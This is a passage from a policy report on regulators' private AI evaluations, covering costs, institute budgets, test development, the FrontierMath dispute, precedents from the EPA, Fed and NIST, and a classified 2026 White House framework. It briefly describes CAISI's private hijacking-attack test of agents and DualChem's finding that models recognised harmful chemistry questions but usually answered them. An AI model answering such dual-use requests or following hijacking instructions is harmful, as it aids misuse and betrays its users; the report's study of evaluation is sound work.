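Replacing a third of the items raises the annual cost by only 9%. Some items would need replacing even if none leaked. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. New items also have to be harder than the old ones. If they take twice as much work, replacement raises the annual cost by 18%.

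The cost depends far more on how strictly the regulator protects its items. If it wrote an entirely new test for each of the 15 models, the items alone would cost $62 million a year and the total would be about $77 million, not including any staff hired to manage the extra work. Single-use tests are therefore realistic for a small, especially sensitive part of the battery, but hardly for all of it.

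The computing figure is the least certain. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 161 tasks about scientific images, found that the cost per task varied nearly 100-fold between models. A regulator can't skip the expensive models, since they may well be the most capable. If the average attempt cost ten times as much as assumed here, the annual total with replacement would rise to about $45 million.

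### What testing institutes have now

CAISI couldn't afford this battery on its 2026 budget. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the fiscal year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The $10 million also has to cover CAISI's work besides private tests.

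CAISI's budget may grow. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* puts its current funding at $11 million and describes a plan to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also proposed removing the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI may hire, but withdrew that too.

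Money approved for later years doesn't immediately replace staff who have left. NIST reported in an earlier budget presentation that the agency as a whole had lost about 420 employees by May 2025.

AISI has a much larger budget. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of it, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year, or nearly five times the cost of the battery above. AISI has over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent ministry, DSIT. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but it may cover several years. AISI also spends a lot on things other than tests, including, by its own account, more than £15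 million in research grants.

The EU's AI Office is harder to compare with either institute because it has to enforce the AI Act for general-purpose models as well as evaluate them. Even its total staff would therefore be a poor measure of its testing capacity.

Older regulators are far larger. *Certified Safe* reports that the FAA's aircraft certification service employs over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, of which $2.4 billion came from fees that companies pay. But the FDA's medical work covers about 30,000 products and 40,000 production and development sites, and Salvador doesn't think an AI regulator would need nearly that much. Besides running the private battery, such a regulator would have to review companies' evidence, inspect their sites and monitor models after release.

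### Four ways to develop a test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four arrangements. A testing institute can develop a test by itself, which protects secret information and keeps the work independent of AI companies but costs a lot of public money. It can work with contractors, who bring rare expertise but need coordination. It can give grants to outsiders who work independently and can try riskier ideas and repeat one another's work, but the institute then has less control over quality. Finally, AI companies can develop tests themselves, cheaply and with great expertise, but they have an obvious interest in the results.

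Company-written tests can't serve as a regulator's private tests, because the company would know the questions. But a regulator could write private questions on the same skills as a company's published test and compare the scores. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a test of medicinal chemistry that a regulator could use this way.

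Grants raise a subtler problem because the recipient normally keeps a copy of what it writes. Grants also tend to be small. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At the prices assumed above, the largest grant would pay for just under 140 questions.

Thurnherr and colleagues promise nine criteria for choosing among the four arrangements but list only eight. Here are those eight, applied to a test that uses classified weapons knowledge and to a general coding test.

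| Criterion | Classified weapons test | General coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Mostly in government and a few contractors | Common in companies and universities |
| Secret information | Authors need security clearances | None needed |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Usually low, since there are many tests |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in government, because the public would bear the harm | Less important, but companies want high scores |
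| Access to the model | A version without safeguards, perhaps with retraining | Ordinary access |
| Cost of development | High | Moderate, mostly for software environments |
| Skill in testing methods | Needs experts in elicitation, many of whom work for companies | Widely available |
| Ease of checking the test | Only people with clearances can check it | Any good programmer can check it under a secrecy agreement |

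Nearly every row of the table favours having government build the weapons test. Thurnherr and colleagues agree, and would have testing institutes and related public bodies develop in-house a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The exception is elicitation, where government may need help. Outside engineers could build the agent software on harmless tasks, so that they never see the classified ones.

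Much of the work on biological risk falls outside this category. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that it needs no clearance, because a test can measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems, as SecureBio's virology test does. The memo recommends giving grants to several outside groups to study how much unclassified information from a model helps people make biological weapons, and perhaps legally requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

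The coding test is a good job for contractors. The regulator should own the items. It should also have a second contractor check them, because OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench tests showed that many faulty tasks can end up in a test. A contract is better than a grant because it lets the regulator specify who keeps copies.

The regulator can sometimes use other organisations' unpublished datasets instead of writing its own tests, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation. This is cheap, but it limits the tests to subjects for which somebody has suitable data and is willing to share it.

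### DualChem

DualChem is an example of a government and a contractor developing a test together. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data, signed a joint research agreement with CAISI in February 2025 and announced the benchmark twenty months later, in October 2026.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI and other government experts helped decide the scope and question categories. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them, according to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026). Each question could come from an honest researcher or someone with harmful plans.

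Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model's help and about 48% with it. The models often identified that a question could have a harmful use but usually answered it anyway. This finding is useful to a regulator because a test made up only of openly malicious requests would have missed it.

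The division of work seems sensible. A small institute got 600 expert questions without recruiting dozens of chemists, and Scale says government must interpret the results and make policy decisions. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, says the questions are held out so that models can't have seen them.

But DualChem's questions are less secret than *Certified Safe* requires. Scale ran the tests, so both it and the government have the questions. If Scale tested closed models through their makers' ordinary services, those companies received the questions too. Scale also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale. There is no sign that anyone has misused the questions, but a regulator would want a contract that keeps the people who write its tests separate from the people who sell training data.

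Fenkell says Scale could build more tests like this "across any domains that they care about". That would be convenient for CAISI, but relying on one supplier would make it hard to switch to another or to judge the tests' quality. Splitting the work among several contractors would cost more to coordinate but would limit what any one of them could leak.

### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath dispute shows what can go wrong when the company being tested pays for the test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems.

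Epoch AI was free to test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI says its contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have been more open.

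The arrangement became controversial after a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In reply, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. When OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI was still finishing the set of 50 problems and couldn't yet use them to check the result. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to pay, because a good test helps it measure its own progress. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders first.

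The 50 problems were an improvement but a weak check. If a model solved half of them and half of the other 250, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/250), or 7.7 points. Under Xiao and Cheng's rule of 2.8 standard errors, the check would reliably detect only an advantage of about 22 points or more. OpenAI also had the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

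People who cite the benchmark can now at least take its funding into account. Our World in Data discloses the funding next to the scores and notes that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Disclosure wouldn't be enough for a regulator. If companies pay for a private test, they should not own the test items, have copies of them, or have any say over what the regulator publishes.

### Fees and influence

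Companies could easily afford the battery. Divided among 15 models, $16.7 million comes to $1.1 million each, about 1% of the $100 million that *Certified Safe* gives as the cost of training a leading model in 2024. Salvador suggests that an AI regulator could charge fees, as the FDA does, and use some of the money to help small firms pay for approval.

Salvador also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Company fees supply slightly more than half of the FDA's medical safety budget, and they generally come with specific goals such as reducing the burden of the approval process. An AI regulator could be more vulnerable because far fewer companies would pay its fees. If five companies paid equal shares, losing one would cut its fee income by a fifth. The regulator would therefore have a reason to avoid demands that might lead a company to delay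 a model or release it in another country.

A fixed fee would reduce this risk if the law set the amount and the company paid it before the test, whatever the result. The regulator could also pay its permanent staff from general taxation and use fees only for computing and new items. Under the budget above, taxpayers would then cover about $12 million a year, including security and the studies with novices.

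Free computing can create a similar dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. The lab's job is to detect and monitor biological threats, so this isn't a direct conflict of interest. AISI would have one if it came to need such credits to test the same companies' models.

Private testers can be captured too. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that testers who depend on AI companies for repeat business may give favourable assessments. They suggest that public bodies negotiate model access on the testers' behalf and see the contracts, which would make it harder for companies to punish testers for unfavourable results.

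### Competition for staff

Permanent staff are the largest item in the budget, and the assumed salary may be too low to attract people from AI companies. Raising it by $100,000 per person would add $4 million a year, nearly the cost of writing the entire battery of tests again.

Governments also struggle to hire AI experts for reasons besides money. According to *Certified Safe*, about 15% of Americans work in government, compared with 9% of people with PhDs and 5% of people with PhDs in AI. AI PhDs rated government below universities and companies for career growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their own research. Background checks and security clearances may put off others.

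Salvador thinks the problem is manageable because few models would go through certification at once, and academics could help with particular projects. He also suggests that trusted companies supply automated tests, so that the regulator would need rare expertise only among its senior decision-makers. This last idea works poorly for a private set of tests, because the companies would know the tests they supplied, and the regulator's staff would get less of the practice that would help them judge a company's evidence.

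### Sharing tests between governments

Several governments want to test the same few models, so it would be wasteful for each to build every test itself. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest dividing the work. Institutes in countries with leading AI companies would develop the tests that need close access to models, and might run the most critical ones for other governments.

If five governments split the cost of the $16.7 million battery equally, each would pay about $3.3 million. But if all five held copies of the items, and each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10%. Governments may also disagree about who can see a test based on one country's intelligence.

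Sharing results and methods is safer than sharing test items. One government would keep each test and run it for the others, who would get the score and a description of the conditions. But the others would depend on that government, and if it changed its priorities, cut the budget or stopped sharing, they would have no test of their own. They would also have to trust a score they couldn't reproduce, which is awkward if the model comes from a company in the testing country.

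Governments could limit both problems if each built its own smaller test of the most important abilities. CAISI and AISI have already reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability using different tasks. Agreement between separate tests is more informative than agreement between two runs of a shared test, because a faulty item or a leak in one government's test wouldn't affect the other's.

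## Can tests that companies and the public cannot see be fair?

A wrong answer key or an impossible task can go unnoticed in a secret test for years, because only a few people can read the items, and most of them wrote or approved the test. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read the problems and their automated checks. A company that fails a private test may suspect that some items are faulty, but it can't say which ones because it can't read them.

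A test can be fair even if its questions are secret. Learner drivers don't know the route of their driving test, and hardly anyone thinks the examiner should reveal it. But they know which skills the examiner will judge and which mistakes mean failure, and afterwards they get a list of the mistakes they made. The test would be much easier to abuse if the examiner could also keep the rules and the reasons for the result secret.

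An AI regulator could abuse a private test, or bias it by accident, without anyone outside noticing. If it wrote its hacking tasks around software tools that one company's models already handle well, that company would have an advantage, and its rivals would see only their own low scores. Political pressure would be just as hard to detect. An official could delay a disfavoured company's model by citing a bad score that nobody could check, or help a favoured company by ignoring one.

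Publishing everything would solve these problems, but companies could again train their models for the test. A regulator can ease this conflict by publishing some parts of a test and hiding others.

### Four things a regulator can hide

| What the regulator hides | Why it might | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Companies could train on them | Faulty items last longer |
| The method (subjects, set-up and grading) | Companies could exploit quirks in the grading | Outsiders can't judge whether the test measures what it is supposed to |
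| The pass mark | Companies could tune a model to land just inside it | The regulator can move the mark after seeing a score |
| The results | They could show attackers which models to use or which weaknesses to exploit | The public can't tell whether the regulator acted on a bad result |

Regulators have by far the strongest case for hiding the test items, because a private test doesn't work unless they stay secret. There is less reason to hide the method, since a company can guess much of it anyway.

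Whether the pass mark should be secret is harder to judge. If a rule restricted any model that scored at least 30% on a hacking test, a company could weaken its model just enough to score 29%. A secret mark would prevent this, but the company couldn't plan for it, and an official could quietly lower it from 30% to 25% after seeing a score of 27%.

To rule out secretly changing the pass mark, the regulator could publish a hash of the mark combined with a long random number before the test. Afterward, it would reveal both numbers so that anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the mark hadn't changed. Without the random number, anyone could work out the mark early by hashing all 101 whole-number percentages. The regulator could commit to the test items the same way.

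### The EPA's unannounced emissions tests

After Volkswagen's cars turned out to detect the official emissions test, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added tests that carmakers couldn't anticipate. In a letter of 25 September 2015, it told them that it might test any car under driving conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use, but not which conditions it would choose.

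Only the test items were secret. Carmakers knew the emission limits and the legal definition of a defeat device, which is roughly any control that makes a car's emissions system less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

The new tests quickly led the EPA to accuse Volkswagen again, in November 2015, this time over larger diesel engines in about 10,000 cars, including Audis and Porsches. The cars' software changed its behaviour about 23 minutes into a drive, one second after the first phases of the standard test end. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose eight pieces of emissions software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and credited the expanded testing with finding them. Fiat Chrysler settled two years later and paid a civil penalty of $305 million.

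In the Fiat Chrysler case, high emissions on a secret test gave the EPA a reason to ask what the software was doing, but did not decide the case. When the agency accused the company, it was still investigating whether the software was an illegal defeat device or had a legitimate purpose, and the company had a chance to explain.

The EPA's approach is a good precedent for unpredictable tests of public requirements, but secret testing would be harder for AI. A gram of nitrogen oxides is the same in any driving conditions, and a carmaker can repeat the measurement once the EPA names the conditions. A score on a hacking test depends on which items are chosen and how testers elicit the model's abilities, so a company has more legitimate grounds to dispute it. The EPA can also test a car in its own laboratory without the maker watching, whereas a regulator has to send its test to any AI company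 that hosts its own model.

Catching the original fraud didn't require secrecy either. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found suspiciously high emissions by driving Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads, in conditions that the software didn't detect as a test.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve's stress tests are closer to a secret test that decides approval, because a calculation that banks couldn't fully see determined how much capital they needed. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mostly shareholders' money. Each year the Fed describes an imaginary severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. Suppose a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 8.5%, and the bank plans to pay out another 0.5% in dividends over a year. The Fed adds the 3.5-point fall to the 0.5% and requires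 a buffer of 4%. The minimum buffer is 2.5%.

Banks knew the recession scenario, the formula for the buffer and one another's results, but the Fed kept the details of its loss models confidential. From 2019 it published fuller descriptions of the models and showed how they would treat sets of hypothetical loans, but this was not enough for a bank to reproduce its own result.

The Fed gave two main reasons for keeping its models secret. First, a bank that knew the models could rearrange its business to get a better result without becoming safer, much as an AI company can train for a known test. Second, if every bank used the Fed's models for its own planning, they would all miss the same risks. Similarly, AI companies that knew a regulator's whole test might stop looking for dangers it didn't cover.

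Despite the secrecy, a bank could roughly predict its result in the Fed's stress tests from its result the year before. Glasserman and Tangirala found in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated.

The Fed did allow some outside scrutiny. A council of academics advised it on how it checked its models, and banks could ask it to reconsider a result. After such requests, it cut Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% in 2024 and Morgan Stanley's from 5.1% to 4.3% in 2025. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a cut of 0.8 points lowers required capital by $4 billion. So an appeal can work even when the method is partly secret, but secret calculations can produce expensive results that the regulator later revises.

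Banking and business groups still sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed was setting binding requirements without the public notice and comment that US law requires for new rules. The day before, the Fed had announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios, citing changes in administrative law. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models in full and to take comments on important changes before using them. Governor Michael Barr opposed the plan. In February 2026 the Fed kept existing buffers in place until 2027, so that the next ones could reflect public comments on the models.

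The Fed's retreat is a warning to any regulator that wants to turn a secret calculation into a legal requirement. It isn't good evidence that secrecy made the stress tests worse, because the pressure on the Fed was mainly legal and political. An AI regulator is in an easier position. A bank that knows the Fed's models and the scenario can calculate its result, but an AI company could know a test's subjects, grading and pass mark and still be unable to work out its score without the test items.

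### NIST's withheld face images

NIST's face recognition tests come closest to publishing everything except the test items. Since 2017, developers have been able to submit software at almost any time, though NIST limits how often. NIST runs the software on its own computers with images the developers never see, such as police and visa photographs. It withholds the images because they show real people and because developers could otherwise tune their software to them.

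NIST publishes the test plan, the measures of error and the results, with each developer's name. It also provides sample images and checks that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's. This helps prevent disputes after a bad score about whether NIST installed the software correctly. NIST sets no pass mark because it doesn't approve or forbid anything.

In 2019 NIST used over 18 million images to test 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers for differences between demographic groups. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two Asian or Black people than two white people. NIST published its method and named the developers, so buyers could compare products and critics could argue about the measures without seeing the private images.

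NIST could do this because companies gave it their software, but makers of leading AI models are reluctant to do the same. Participation was also voluntary, and Amazon, which then sold face recognition to police, didn't submit its product. Face recognition results are also easier to grade, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Deciding whether an answer gives "real help" with a weapon takes judgement, so an AI regulator would need more outside scrutiny of its grading than NIST does.

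### The White House's unpublished framework

In 2026 the US government kept far more secret than any of these agencies had. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see its own result.

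The order also called for the design of a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August but didn't publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, says that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still unavailable to the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

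Press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reveal some of the framework's contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define "advanced capabilities" or "national security". Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. During it, the model stays in a high-security environment, access is restricted even for the company's employees, and the system logs who uses the model. Open-weight models are exempt, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering including them.

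The table compares this with the three precedents and with the private tests in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

| Test | Items | Method | Pass mark | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's extra tests | Secret | Public in outline | Public legal limits | Public when the EPA accuses a company |
| Fed's stress tests before the reforms | Public scenario | Partly secret | Public formula | Public, bank by bank |
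| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret | Public | None | Public, by developer |
| CAISI's private tests of GLM-5.2 | Secret | Public in outline | None | Public |
| White House framework | Classified | Classified | Classified | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |

The procedure around the test caused most of the dispute, but the table leaves it out. The public doesn't know exactly which models qualify, who weighs the evidence, how the government chooses trusted partners, or what happens after a bad result. Under *Certified Safe*, by contrast, each company would have its requirements in writing.

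A company also can't be sure how voluntary the process is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy notes that the government had never used this power for a comparable purpose. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fear of a similar directive might well lead a company to agree to a review whose rules it would otherwise challenge.

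### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It asked for the same records on a related government programme for fixing software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced any records by the time Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

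Two weeks later, the White House science office made the first release, which contained 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), it revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request. He told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records" and that the office can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep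 some advice confidential.

### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is a good reason to hide the tests. A hacking test might include an unfixed software flaw, and if a threshold were published, companies would know how much ability their models could keep without triggering a review.

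When reporters asked about the secrecy of the unclassified procedure, an official replied that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is a poor reason to hide it. A better reason would be that details of where the government holds unreleased models could help thieves, but the government could remove those details and publish the rest.

Critics from across the political spectrum have accepted some secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other groups wrote to the president. The groups range from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They agree that the government may withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but they want it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, partly because Congress is writing its own rules for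 the same models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar distinction. It would withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack but publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. It argues that an outside evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a hidden evaluation can't do. Secrecy also invites people to suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or lost it for lack of them.

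This suspicion has some basis, though that basis isn't evidence that anyone rigged a review. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that, earlier in 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". If officials then held back an Anthropic model, citing a secret score, nobody outside could tell whether the score or the dispute was the reason, and the government would have trouble proving it had acted fairly even if it had.

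Smaller companies have a more practical complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists "a variety of smaller companies" at the meeting on 4 August, alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company that wasn't invited has to design its model and plan its release without seeing rules that its largest competitors have read.

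The secrecy may also weaken the programme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes an industry worry that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. If they don't, the programme would miss the companies that the government knows least about.

### Limits on CAISI's publishing

Secrecy about the framework coincided with limits on CAISI, the institute that had been publishing the most. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI would continue to test models internally. According to Gizmodo, the directive came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological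 weapons. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The objections came from both parties. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, praised the National Security Agency's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

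The pause was incomplete. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it nine days later. Assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. All three concern Chinese models, but the GLM-5.2 report also gives scores for American ones, including 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the highest of the models it lists. The administration therefore allowed at least some numbers on American models' hacking ability to be published after the reported directive.

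ABC News's November report that the centre had stopped publishing is therefore too broad for the whole period since June. It may be more accurate for pre-release reviews of American models, which matter most for an approval system.

A regulator can also mislead by publishing only some of its results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in an August letter that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI dropped the tests, ran them and withheld the results, or lacked the time. They could if CAISI had published a list of its planned tests.

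Khanna also asked about CAISI's leaders. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was forced out four days after taking charge in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These events make results harder to trust when nobody else can check the test, though none of them shows that anyone changed a result.

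### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish a test's specifications while keeping its items secret. CAISI's July report shows how much a tester can disclose this way. It describes the simulated workplace used in CAISI's private test of hijacking attacks, four tasks that an attacker might want done, and the use of 31 publicly known attacks. CAISI finds the most effective attack against each model on one set of cases, then scores the model on another. A company could build a similar test from this description and estimate roughly how its model would do, but it couldn't memorise CAISI's cases.

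The same approach would work for a classified process. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked the administration to explain its standards in an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary. A regulator could likewise publish its definitions, procedure and appeal rights, and put the test items in a classified annex.

A test's specification doesn't show whether the answer key is wrong. Releasing the test items later can expose such errors, but by then the company may have replaced the model and lost months of sales. Some items on biological weapons could never be released safely. Delayed release is therefore better for improving the next test than for correcting an unfair result.

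Outside reviewers can find faults while the test is still in use. Suppose they sign a confidentiality agreement, read 200 randomly chosen items from a large test and find 10 faulty. They could report that about 5% of the whole test is faulty, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%, without revealing any items. They could also use the results to check whether the faults hurt one company's models more than another's. The regulator shouldn't be free to dismiss reviewers whose findings it dislikes. Banks sued the Fed even though it had a council of academics, so private review is unlikely to satisfy companies that face a binding decision.

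For that they need an appeal. Suppose a rule allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 10% of 400 private requests, and a model gives 52, or 13%. If k of the 52 items turn out to be faulty and the regulator removes them, the new rate is

(52 − k)/(400 − k)

This falls to 10% or less once k reaches 14. The company would therefore have to show that at least 14 of the 52 items were faulty.

The company needs to see those 52 items, but not the other 348. The regulator could show the 52 to an outside expert who works for the company on the appeal but is barred from working on its models. American courts often use a similar arrangement when a lawsuit involves trade secrets. If the regulator retired all 52 afterwards, replacing them at the $1,950 per question assumed in the budget would cost about $100,000. The company would challenge only items that hurt it, so a neutral reviewer should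 also check a sample of the other 348 for harmful answers that the grader missed.

The safest way to use a private result is to open an inquiry, as the EPA did, rather than to decide approval. Suppose a regulator runs 20 independent private tests on each of 15 models a year, all from honest companies, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Each model would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, so the regulator would wrongly suspect two or three models a year on average. Rejecting those models would be a serious injustice, while questioning the companies and retesting the models would be a tolerable nuisance.

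An inquiry also lets the regulator base its decision on evidence that both sides can see. The regulator can write new items on the same subject, run them under agreed conditions, and show them to the company along with the model's answers. Those items can't be reused, but the regulator needs them only for the few models that raise an alarm.

This approach works less well when waiting is dangerous. If a private test suggests that a model can help an amateur make a virus, the regulator may have to stop the release before hearing the company's explanation. The law could allow a temporary hold with a short deadline, after which the regulator would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer or allow the release. Without a deadline, a company could lose as much from an endless inquiry as from a rejection, and would have no decision to appeal.
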